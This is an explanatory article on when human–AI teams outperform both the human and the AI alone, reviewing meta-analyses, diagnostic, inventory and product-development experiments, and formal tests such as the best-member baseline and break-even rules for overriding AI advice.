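# Can human–AI teams keep outperforming both humans and AI alone?

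## What does it mean for a team to outperform both?

A human–AI team is a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system that work on the same task and produce one result, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or a piece of software. For example, a dermatologist might judge a mole with a program's estimate of the cancer risk beside the photograph, or a programmer might write half a function and let a language model finish it. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) traces the hope behind such teams to Joseph Licklider, who wrote in 1960 of a "man-computer symbiosis" in which computers would extend human thinking as well as automate chores.

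Most people who recommend a human–AI team assume that it will do better than either member would alone. That assumption has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on what one compares the team with.

### Three scores

In a hypothetical case, a doctor alone reads 70 out of 100 scans correctly, an AI system alone reads 85, and the doctor reads 77 when shown the AI's opinion. A hospital that compares only the doctor with and without the software will count seven extra correct scans and call the purchase a success. The software alone would have read fifteen more scans correctly than the doctor alone.

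*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of experiments on such teams, gives the usual names for the two comparisons. *Augmentation* means that the team performs better than the human alone. *Synergy* means that it performs better than either the human or the AI alone. To show synergy, a team must beat the *best-member baseline*, which is the higher of the human's and the AI's scores. In the hospital example that baseline is 85, so the team shows augmentation without synergy. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) splits synergy into its two halves and names the neglected one "AI augmentation", which means that the team beats the AI. If the doctor scored 85 and the software 70, a team that scored 77 would show AI augmentation, but the doctor would score higher alone.

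Researchers long overlooked the difference. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) pointed out that many studies had reported that teams performed better when the AI explained its predictions, but in all of them the AI alone was significantly more accurate than both the person and the team. Scores for the AI alone are still often missing. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the meta-analysis, only 171 of 1,955 measured effects include one.

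*Complementarity* means the differences in errors, information or skill between the human and the AI that a team can use to achieve synergy. Many authors use the word for synergy itself, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) separates the two because having complementary abilities makes a better joint result possible but does not guarantee it. For example, a doctor who knows the patient's history and an AI that notices faint fractures may still fail to combine their strengths. If the AI correctly reads every scan that the doctor reads correctly, and some others, then choosing between their answers cannot improve on the AI.

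### The formal test

Theorists usually write the test in terms of loss, a number that rises with error. For yes-or-no questions the loss can be the share of wrong answers; for numerical forecasts it is often the average squared distance from the true value. A team shows synergy on a set of cases when

L(team) < min{ L(human), L(AI) }.

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) uses the field's name for this criterion, "complementarity team performance", and gives it the value 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. The hospital's losses are 0.30 for the doctor, 0.15 for the AI and 0.23 for the team. The team fails the criterion because its loss is 0.08 higher than the AI's.

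The test only compares the team with the person and the AI working alone, so a team can pass it and still be too inaccurate to rely on. For example, a person who is right 45% of the time and an AI that is right 48% of the time pass if together they are right 52% of the time. No team can beat an AI that makes no errors. Because the losses are averages, a team can also do better overall while doing worse for some group of patients.

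Averaging can also hide cases where the team did worse than one of its members. Suppose the human's errors on two cases are 0 and 4, the AI's are 4 and 0, and the team's are 1 and 1. Each member averages 2 and the team averages 1, which is synergy by the standard test. Yet on each case one member had a perfect answer and the team made it worse. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, describes a stricter baseline that takes the better member on each case before averaging. Here that baseline is 0, and the team fails to match it. Ferrario also proves that a team that only ever picks one of its members' answers can at best tie with this baseline. He regards both baselines as legitimate. The average suits someone who must choose one member to deploy everywhere, while the case-by-case version suits work such as medical triage, where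 each error matters by itself. "Synergy" without further qualification refers to the average version, which is standard.

### Three ways of combining

The same person and AI can form very different teams. One method is statistical pooling, in which the person and the AI answer separately and a fixed rule merges their answers, for instance by averaging, voting or taking the more confident one. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) likens this to the wisdom of crowds, except that humans and machines may hold different kinds of information. In its procedure, if the first person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

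Far more often, a person receives the AI's advice and then decides. More than 95% of the systems in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis left the final decision to the human. The result then depends on whether people can tell good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting fake videos. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and they had first been wrong, and they kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

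These rates are enough to work out what would happen to the hypothetical doctor, assuming that the doctor and the AI make errors independently and that a case is settled when they agree.

- **With advice:** both are right on 59.5% of scans. The doctor alone is right on 10.5% and holds firm on four-fifths of those. The AI alone is right on 25.5%, and the doctor accepts about a third of its corrections. The total is 76.6%, which is where the 77 in the example comes from.
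- **With the confirmation tree:** a second doctor of equal skill settles each disagreement and is right 70% of the time. The total is 0.595 + 0.7 × (0.105 + 0.255), or 84.7%.

With the same software and equally skilled doctors, the tree scores eight points higher than advice but still falls just short of the AI's 85%. If the doctors were right 75% of the time instead of 70%, the tree would reach about 88% and show synergy. Real errors are rarely fully independent, so actual gains tend to be smaller. Across the ten datasets, the tree beat advice every time, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

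The remaining method is divided or interactive work, in which the members take different parts of a task or pass drafts back and forth. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried one version in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. A language model broke each question into smaller ones, people answered those on which the model's stated confidence fell below 0.8, and the model assembled the final answer. Teams that divide work or interact can reach a result that neither member would have proposed. This is also the natural way to work on long projects, but experiments have neglected it. Only 3 of the more than 100 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis fixed in advance which subtasks went to the human and which to the AI.

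### Which human, which AI, and at what price

Whether a team outperforms both depends on whose score counts as the human one. Xu and colleagues tested people and GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on questions from nine sources. On a set called Hidden Agenda, which concerns deception, individuals averaged 77.8%, the AI scored 81.7% and a majority vote of the human raters scored 83.3%. An assisted person who averaged 82.5% would show synergy if the human baseline is one person, but not if it is the panel. The test portion had only 60 questions, and the AI and the panel differed by a single one, which is weak evidence for any conclusion.

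*TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgment of AI systems with that of specialists, sets a much higher human baseline. At least two experts attempt each task after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading on the subject, and only the best attempt counts. Hiring more experts raises such a baseline, which is why *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part and what qualified them. For a deployment decision, the sensible comparison is with the person who would otherwise do the job, but a claim to surpass human ability requires comparison with the best expert.

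The AI baseline is also loosely defined. Xu and colleagues score the AI by a vote over 20 responses per question, whereas an ordinary user asks once. A person with AI help might beat a single quick reply but lose to the same model given 20 attempts or more time to reason. The fair comparison is with the AI as one could deploy it alone, at a cost similar to the team's.

Cost can decide the matter even when the scores do not. Berger and colleagues' confirmation tree needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. *TasteVal* avoids the difficulty by giving its experts equal limits on computing and elapsed time. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán propose to subtract the cost instead:

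net gain = gross gain − λ × cost,

where the gross gain is the margin over the better member and λ is the improvement that an institution demands for each unit of effort. Say a team avoids 2 errors per 100 cases, a gain of 0.02, and takes 4 extra minutes per case. A clinic that asks for 0.004 per minute comes out ahead by 0.004. One that asks for 0.01 per minute is behind by 0.02 and should let the better member work alone. Their own illustration is a forensic laboratory where an examiner and a voice-recognition tool nearly always agree, so that each further round of consultation adds little accuracy and delays a trial.

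Accuracy is also not always the right measure. Suppose that on 1,000 scans the AI makes 50 errors, including 10 missed tumours; the doctor makes 100, including 5 missed tumours; and the team makes 60, including 2 missed tumours. The other errors are false alarms. The AI is the most accurate, but if a missed tumour is as bad as 20 false alarms, the weighted losses are 240 for the AI, 195 for the doctor and 98 for the team, so the team outperforms both. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend composite measures like this where rare errors have very serious consequences. They also caution in *AutoAnalysis* that putting speed, accuracy and creative quality on one statistical scale does not make them interchangeable in practice.

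### Two meanings of "over time"

A team's advantage can last in two senses. The first is that it can persist through the steps of a single long task. Building a piece of software, unlike reading a scan, takes hundreds of judgments, each of which depends on earlier ones. A person who catches a mistake at the tenth of a hundred steps may prevent errors in the ninety that follow, and a test made of separate questions can't measure that benefit.

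The other sense concerns months and years, during which both members change. People may learn where the AI makes mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments understate what teams can do, because most give participants no real chance to learn. People may also lose skills they stop using, and developers replace the AI with newer versions. In the mathematical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), synergy ends once the AI passes a threshold beyond which its user would do better to step aside. That point comes sooner the more the human's information overlaps with the AI's. Practice may therefore help a team keep its advantage, while progress in AI may end it. Success in one sense also does not guarantee success in the other, since a team might manage a long project well this year and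 be redundant on the same project next year.

### What a record of synergy is evidence of

The formal test can be computed only after the true answers are known, which is a problem for anyone who must rely on a team today. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán respond by drawing on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. They treat the human, the AI and the procedure that joins them as one such process. Past synergy is then evidence that the process is reliable, and a patient or a judge can cite it in favour of a new result. They call past synergy "evidential rather than constitutive". A team can be reliable without synergy, since someone who simply defers to a perfect AI is reliable but never beats it, and two poor members can show synergy without being reliable.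 Other evidence is also needed, such as whether the process meets the standards of its field and whether the institution trains its staff and monitors errors.

In one of their cases, a mathematics student named Jack uses a free language model that is often mistaken. He makes it show alternative calculations and checks them against his textbook, and over time he and the model correct many of each other's mistakes. His classmate Lloyd then has some reason to accept their joint answer, even though nobody has validated the model on its own.

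The argument is sound, but it is less clear what Lloyd gains from comparing the pair with each member. He wants to know how often the pair is right, and their record of correct answers shows that directly. Synergy matters more to whoever designs the process, because it shows that dropping either member would have made the results worse. The evidence can also go out of date when the model is updated. Ferrario and colleagues define the process by a fixed task, procedure and AI, so a new version of the model changes the process that produced the record. They accept that updates can weaken the case, and ask institutions to report how stable a gain remains.

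Some organisations will keep a person in the process whatever the scores. Berger and colleagues note that courts can hold a human expert responsible for a decision, and the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. Turchi and colleagues add that people affected by a decision may be owed an account of who contributed what to it. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, augmentation is the relevant measure, and the hospital with scores of 70, 85 and 77 has good reason to keep its team. The team reads eight fewer scans in every hundred correctly than the AI would alone, but a doctor is answerable for each one. The doctor provides real oversight only while still able to recognise a bad recommendation, and Berger and colleagues warn that routine reliance on advice may weaken that ability.

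## How often do teams beat their better member in experiments?

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that, on average, human–AI teams did better than the person alone but worse than the better member alone. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone calls this "our most surprising finding", since many people would have expected the combination to do much better. However, results varied widely between experiments, most of which tested AI that predates today's language models.

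### The meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers. They kept a paper only if it reported an original experiment with scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, and enough detail to work out how much the scores varied. The 74 papers that qualified contained 106 experiments, which gave 370 comparisons because many experiments tried several kinds of team or scored them in several ways.

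Some experiments measured accuracy, others measured error or had judges rate quality. To put them on one scale, the analysis uses Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples:

g = (1 − 3/(4N − 9)) × (team average − baseline average) / s.

Here N is the number of participants in the two groups together and s is their pooled standard deviation.

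The teams' average effect size (g) was −0.23 compared with their better member (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) and 0.64 compared with the human alone (0.53 to 0.74). On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 13 points, that would put the team 3 points below its better member and about 8 points above the human alone.

The synergy figure is robust. It moved to −0.25 when Vaccaro and colleagues removed 11 outlying results, and stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when they left out any single experiment or paper. The augmentation figure of 0.64 is less secure. Less precise studies found larger gains over the human alone, as one would expect if researchers tend not to publish small studies with disappointing results. Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for this, so the figure may be too high. They found no such pattern for synergy.

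The method is slightly biased against teams because the baseline is the higher of two measured averages, and each measurement is partly luck. Suppose a person and an AI both have a true score of 75, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. The higher of the two measurements will average about 76, so a team has to beat 76 to show synergy, even though both members' true score is 75. This bias matters only when the members are close in ability, and it can't explain the largest losses in the data, which occur where the AI is better.

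### Birds and hotel reviews

Results depended heavily on which member was better to begin with. Where the human alone outperformed the AI alone, the average g for synergy was 0.46. Where the AI was better, it was −0.54. People still gained a lot from a superior AI, with an average augmentation of 0.74, but they ended up only a little over halfway between their own score and the AI's. (That is approximate, because the two comparisons use different standard deviations.)

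Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. Participants from the same pool used the same interface to classify bird images and to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In the bird task, the human–AI team was nine percentage points more accurate than its better member. In the review task, the team was four points less accurate than the AI alone, although the AI's help raised people's accuracy by fourteen points.

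Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can tell real reviews from fake ones only slightly better than chance has little basis for overruling a program that is right almost three times in four. This is a hypothesis, and part of the pattern would appear without it. Suppose people in both tasks accepted 34% of the AI's corrections and rejected 80% of its mistaken advice, the rates that Berger and colleagues measured. If errors were independent, the bird team would score 81.3%, just above its better member, and the review team 63.2%, far below the AI. So equal skill at handling advice can produce a small gain in one task and a large loss in the other. But the bird team actually scored 90%, well above 81.3%, which suggests that those participants were unusually good at choosing between their own answer and the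 AI's.

The overall average therefore depends on which tasks researchers studied. Subgroup averages of 0.46 and −0.54 combine to about −0.23 if the human was the better member in roughly 30% of the comparisons. If the human had been better in 70% of them, the overall average would have been about +0.16, and the main reported finding would have been that teams usually outperform their better member.

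### Choosing and creating

Synergy also varied with the kind of task. It averaged −0.27 in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 in creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text or an image. The difference is statistically significant, but the confidence interval for creation tasks runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the data are compatible with no synergy in those tasks. About 85% of the 370 comparisons involved decision tasks, and only 34 involved creation tasks.

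Vaccaro and colleagues think creative tasks suit teams because they combine work that people do well with work that AI does well. An illustrator might come up with the idea for a picture and have the AI fill in the background. But in most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each answered the whole question, and the person then chose the final answer. The three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance averaged 0.22. With only four comparisons, the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the value of dividing the work is still almost unknown.

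Explaining the AI's answer and stating its confidence, two features that designers often add to AI advice, made no significant difference. However, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same 74 studies and found that explanations were associated with synergy when participants also learned the right answers afterwards.

### How far the average applies

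Teams probably showed synergy in about two in five of the 106 experiments. This rough estimate is based on the average result, −0.23, and its standard error, about 0.08. With 106 experiments, that standard error implies that results vary from one experiment to the next with a standard deviation of about 0.08 × √106, or 0.8. If the results follow a bell curve centred on −0.23, about 39% of them lie above zero. The true share could differ if they do not follow a bell curve.

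Most of this variation is real. For synergy, I², the percentage of variation between results that sampling error cannot explain, was 97.7%. Task type and the members' relative skill account for some of the variation, but Vaccaro and colleagues say much remains unexplained. The figure of −0.23 is therefore not a reliable forecast for any one hospital's or company's team.

The sample is also narrow. The search window closed only seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most of these experiments tested older systems that put a label or a number on a case and could not discuss it. Because the person almost always made the final decision, the analysis mostly measures one way of combining human and AI. It also leaves out tasks that neither can do alone, which have no baseline but are arguably where a team is most useful.

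MIT Sloan's article gives demand forecasting and medical diagnosis as examples of tasks where AI alone had beaten human–AI teams. Researchers have since tried language models in both fields.

### An inventory game

A shopkeeper who orders too little loses sales, and one who orders too much pays to store the surplus. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, turned this problem into a game and had 69 people play it in a classroom. In each round the player saw the stock in hand, past demand and a description of the product, and decided how many units to order. Deliveries could arrive late or never. The score was

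max{ profit / (p × total demand), 0 },

where p is the profit margin on one unit. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand without ever holding leftover stock, which is more than anyone could realistically achieve.

Each participant was assigned three games based on real sales data, each with a different form of help, and the researchers randomised the pairing. Some help came from a conventional ordering algorithm, which estimates demand from past sales and calculates a target stock level. The rest came from a language model that saw the algorithm's recommendation and could depart from it. The researchers also ran the algorithm and the language model without any human.

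| Who decides | Help available | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | None | 0.376 |
| Language model | Algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person | Algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Person | Both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| Language model | Algorithm's recommendation and a person's guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |

Baek and colleagues tested for synergy by averaging results over the three games. The team averaged 0.534 and the better baseline 0.484, a gain of about 10% that would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0001). The AI alone did slightly better than the people without it. In the older experiments, teams usually did worse than the AI when the AI was the better member.

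In this test, people in the "human-only" baseline had the algorithm's recommendation. Baek and colleagues chose this baseline because many companies already operate this way. The language model in the AI-only arm had the same algorithm, so the comparison is a fair test of what a language model adds. Because nobody in the experiment worked unaided, it doesn't show how well people would have done by themselves. They might have scored lower, but the algorithm alone performed worst of all, and its recommendations may have led some people to order worse than they otherwise would have.

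The AI baseline could also have been stronger. In the researchers' separate tests on real products with reliable delivery times, a different automated method scored 0.537, against 0.525 for the one used in the classroom. In the higher-scoring method, the language model only estimated demand and the algorithm worked out the order. Those tests used Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, which are their developers' lighter models, and a more capable model might leave people less to correct.

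People seem to have helped by spotting things that the model missed. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock in transit, so it recommended ordering too little. The language model sometimes failed to detect this, and participants then ordered more than it recommended. In a game about a blazer, they ordered less than the model during the summer and more as autumn approached. Having control over each order may have helped, because people who could only send guidance every four rounds did no better than the model alone.

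### Does each person gain, or only the average?

Teams can score higher on average than both people alone and the AI alone, even if no individual team beats its better member. Suppose the AI scores 60, a weak player scores 40 alone and a strong player scores 80 alone. When each player is paired with the AI, the weak player copies it and scores 60, while the strong player ignores it and scores 80. The teams average 70, compared with 60 for both the AI and the average person alone. This counts as synergy for the group, although neither team scored higher than its better member would have alone.

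Baek and colleagues could not check this directly, since nobody played the same game both with and without the language model. They proved a lower bound instead. Call a person's better baseline a, meaning the higher of that person's solo score and the AI's, and call the person's score with the AI's help b. Then

P(b > a) ≥ the largest value, over all scores t, of F_a(t) − F_b(t),

where F_a(t) is the share of people whose better baseline is at most t, and F_b(t) is the share whose team score is at most t. For example, if 70% of people have a better baseline of 50 or less but only 30% score 50 or less in a team, then at least 40% must have done better in the team.

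The bound was 60.5%, 30.2% and 35.9% in the three games, and Baek and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of people truly benefited. The evidence is convincing for the game with 60.5%, but the other two figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because each rests on groups of only about 21 people and the method uses the largest gap between two curves. Two groups of that size drawn from the same population would typically show a gap of 15 to 20 percentage points by chance. The average gain per person was clearly positive only in the game with the 60.5% bound, and the estimate was slightly negative in one of the others.

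### Doctors and language models

In medicine, how well a team performs appears to depend a great deal on how doctor and model are combined. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use a language model in addition to their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. Graders scored the physicians' reasoning, including which diagnoses they considered, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed.

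The physicians with the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, and about 14 points higher than those using it. The physicians with the model spent 519 seconds per case, against 565 for those without it, but this difference could also be due to chance.

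Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found the opposite when they pooled answers. They took 2,133 written cases and 40,762 sets of diagnoses from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians practise on cases with known solutions. They then asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to each rank the five most likely diagnoses for the same cases.

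A fixed formula combined the lists. A diagnosis earns 1 point for being first on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Those points are multiplied by a weight based on how accurate the list's source had been on other cases. Say a physician with weight 1 lists pneumonia and then heart failure, while a model with weight 1.2 lists heart failure first and pneumonia third. Pneumonia gets 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 points and heart failure gets 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, so the combined list puts heart failure first.

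These mixed groups outperformed individual physicians, individual models, groups of physicians and groups of models. Adding even one physician to a model improved its accuracy, although four of the five models were better than the average physician. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to physicians and models making different mistakes. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those. For each model, then, a typical physician could supply a correct diagnosis that the model had missed in at least about 10% of all cases (30% of 34%).

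The physicians in this study never saw the models' answers, so they could not be misled by a bad suggestion or dismiss a good one. That may be why pooling succeeded where giving physicians access to a model did not, but the two studies also differ in their doctors, cases and scoring, so the comparison is only suggestive. The models are also old by now, and the gain from pooling could shrink with newer models that miss fewer diagnoses, because physicians would have fewer to add.

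Reviews of the wider medical literature find that synergy is uncommon. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of human–AI teams in health care. AI generally helped clinicians, but teams outperformed both members less often than expected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 140 studies, found that most of the studies reported benefits for teams, but that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

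AI may help doctors a great deal without producing synergy. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, read Claude Sonnet 4.5's suggestions, and then diagnosed the cases again. Senior physicians went from 58.7% to 83.3% correct, and less senior ones from 42.2% to 68.8%. This is strong augmentation, though some of the gain may come from a second look at the cases. Whether it is also synergy depends on how the model alone scores on the same 40 cases.

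*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compared several formats for a model's advice in a radiology experiment. Physicians who received the model's standard answer were 5 percentage points more accurate than physicians without advice, and those who received a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither difference was statistically significant.

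### A field experiment with no AI-only arm

To tell whether a team beats its better member, researchers need to know how the AI performs alone, but some of the best-designed experiments on working with AI do not measure this. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), for example, reports a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. They spent a day in 2024 developing ideas for products, packaging or marketing in response to real problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Experts rated each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition it came from.

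Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. In this experiment, AI helped individuals, and one person with AI could match two people without it. Adding AI to a pair raised the average score by about 0.15 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. But about 15% of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with 6% of those from individuals without AI.

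None of the four groups was GPT-4 by itself, so these results are all about augmentation. Without an AI-only score, nobody can say whether the teams beat the AI, although *The Cybernetic Teammate* refers to a "unique synergy" between human collaboration and AI. A substantial share of the participants with AI kept more than 75% of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. They may have improved the result greatly through what they asked for and rejected, or they may have submitted roughly what GPT-4 would have written on its own.

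One finding suggests that people contributed something in choosing between ideas. Each participant or pair came up with five ideas, then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for the groups with AI. The groups with AI still ended up with better ideas because their five were better to begin with. But if people judge ideas better before they have worked on them with an AI, a company might do well to have GPT-4 draft the ideas and let someone who was not involved choose among them.

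The researchers could easily have made the missing comparison by giving GPT-4 the same briefs, without a person to guide it, and mixing its proposals in with the others for the evaluators to score. Product development is the kind of open-ended work for which the meta-analysis found its most promising but least certain results, based on only 34 comparisons.

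## When can a team beat its better member?

A team beats its better member if it corrects more of that member's mistakes than it adds of its own. We can calculate how many mistakes the team could correct and how few it can add before it loses this advantage.

### The either-right ceiling

When a team only chooses between its members' answers, it has a right answer to choose unless both members are wrong. The most it can score is therefore

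either-right ceiling = 1 − P(both wrong).

In the hypothetical hospital, the doctor alone reads 70% of scans correctly and the AI reads 85%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5% of scans. A team that chooses between their readings can then be right on at most 95.5% of scans, 10.5 points better than the AI alone. But if the doctor also misreads every scan that the AI misreads, choosing between their readings can't beat the AI's 85%.

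When each answer is either right or wrong, the ceiling is Ferrario's case-by-case baseline, which credits the team with the better member's answer on every case. To reach it, someone would have to know each time which member was right.

### The break-even rule for overriding

Suppose an AI is right at rate a, and a person reviews its answers. The person fixes a share c of the AI's errors and spoils a share w of its correct answers. The team's accuracy is then

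a + (1 − a)c − aw,

which is higher than the AI's only if

(1 − a)c > aw.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses the same accounting for methods that overrule a majority vote. The change in accuracy is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of correct answers made wrong, divided by the number of cases. Replacing one wrong answer with another does not change accuracy.

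When an AI is accurate, a person has few errors to fix and many correct answers to spoil. The table shows how many correct answers a person who fixes half of the AI's errors (c = 0.5) can spoil before the team does worse than the AI alone.

| AI alone | Errors fixed per 1,000 cases | w must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 50 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 25 | 2.6% |
| 98% | 10 | 1.0% |

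If a reviewer catches half the errors of a 98% accurate AI but wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers, the team makes about ten more errors per thousand cases than the AI would alone.

The rule also explains why the hypothetical doctor did badly with advice. If errors are independent and the doctor takes and rejects advice at the rates in Berger and colleagues' data, the doctor fixes 56% of the AI's errors but spoils about 20% of its correct answers. To break even, the doctor could spoil only about 10%, which would mean accepting two-thirds of the AI's corrections instead of one-third.

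When the human is the better member, the team can beat the human alone only if the AI's advice fixes more errors than it causes.

### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Campagner and colleagues turn this accounting into a general test. For each case, they record whether the human's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right. They call the eight possible combinations reliance patterns. The table shows how often each occurred in two of their seven clinical case studies.

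| Human's first answer | AI's answer | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
| right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |

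Write R for right and W for wrong, in the order human, AI, final decision. RWR then stands for the number of cases where the human was right, the AI was wrong and the team sided with the human. The team beats the AI if it fixes more of the AI's errors than it spoils correct answers:

RWR + WWR > WRW + RRW.

It beats the human if the same is true of the human's answers:

WRR + WWR > RWW + RRW.

Suppose the team never departs from an answer that both members gave, so WWR and RRW are zero. The team then achieves synergy if and only if two conditions hold. The first is RWR > WRW, which Campagner and colleagues call *human correction*. It means that when the team sides with the human against the AI, the human is right more often than not. The second is WRR > RWW, or *algorithmic correction*, which means that when the team sides with the AI against the human, the AI is right more often than not.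 If the AI is the better member, human correction is enough by itself, because a team that beats the AI then also beats the human.

This proof does not assume that the errors are independent, and it makes no claim about how people reason. But the conditions come close to restating synergy, so they are most useful for finding out where a team went wrong.

Appropriate reliance on an AI may not be enough for a team to beat it. Researchers often use this term, which Campagner and colleagues define as accepting good advice more often than rejecting it and rejecting bad advice more often than accepting it. Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 cases. A doctor initially disagrees with it on 200 of those 950 and accepts its advice on 60% of the 200, so the team gets the other 80 wrong. The doctor is also right on 35 of the AI's 50 errors and keeps the right answer on 60% of the 35, which corrects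 21 errors. This doctor meets the definition, yet the team is right on 891 cases, 59 fewer than the AI alone.

### Knee scans and colonoscopies

In all seven studies, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. In the knee study, 12 radiologists classified lesions on MRI scans with help from a simulated AI. In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 video clips with a real AI tool. The published counts give these results:

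| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| AI alone | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Team | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Either-right ceiling | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Share of the AI's errors fixed (c) | 66% | 42% |
| Share of the AI's correct answers spoiled (w) | 20% | 5% |
| Human right when the team sided with the human | 46% | 79% |

The knee team had more room to improve than the colorectal team, with a ceiling 14 points above its better member rather than 10, but it finished 3 points below the AI. The radiologists fixed a larger share of the AI's errors than the endoscopists did, but they spoiled far more of its correct answers. By the break-even rule, the team would have matched the AI if they had spoiled about 16% of those answers, but they spoiled 20%.

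The radiologists kept their own answer in 87% of disagreements with the AI. Their answer was right in 46% of those cases, compared with 44% of all disagreements, so their choice of when to keep it was hardly better than always keeping it. The endoscopists switched to the AI's answer in about half of their disagreements. Their own answer was right in 58% of all disagreements but in 79% of those where they kept it, which shows that they could often tell when the AI was wrong.

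A small part of the colorectal gain came from cases where the clinician dropped their first answer even though the AI had given the same one. These changes turned 245 wrong answers into right ones and 173 right answers into wrong ones. A second look at the clip could explain them, even without an AI. Without these changes, the team would have beaten the endoscopists alone by 2.7 points instead of 3.4.

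There are two reasons to be cautious about the knee figures. The counts add up to 1,548 decisions, but 12 radiologists reading 120 lesions each would have made 1,440. The AI was also simulated, as it was in every study except the colorectal one and a study of spinal X-rays. Whoever simulates an AI decides which cases it gets wrong, so its errors may overlap with clinicians' errors more or less than a real system's would.

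### The "dominance trap"

Three of the seven studies showed synergy. They covered spinal X-rays, colorectal endoscopy and endoscopy for ulcerative colitis. In all three, the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate and human correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI can make people less ready to correct it, and they warn against relying on it too much.

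The pattern matches Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that synergy is more common when the human is the better member. In the four failed studies, clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, and most of the damage came from rejecting correct advice, whether because they distrusted the AI or couldn't tell when it was right. These counts do not support over-reliance as the explanation.

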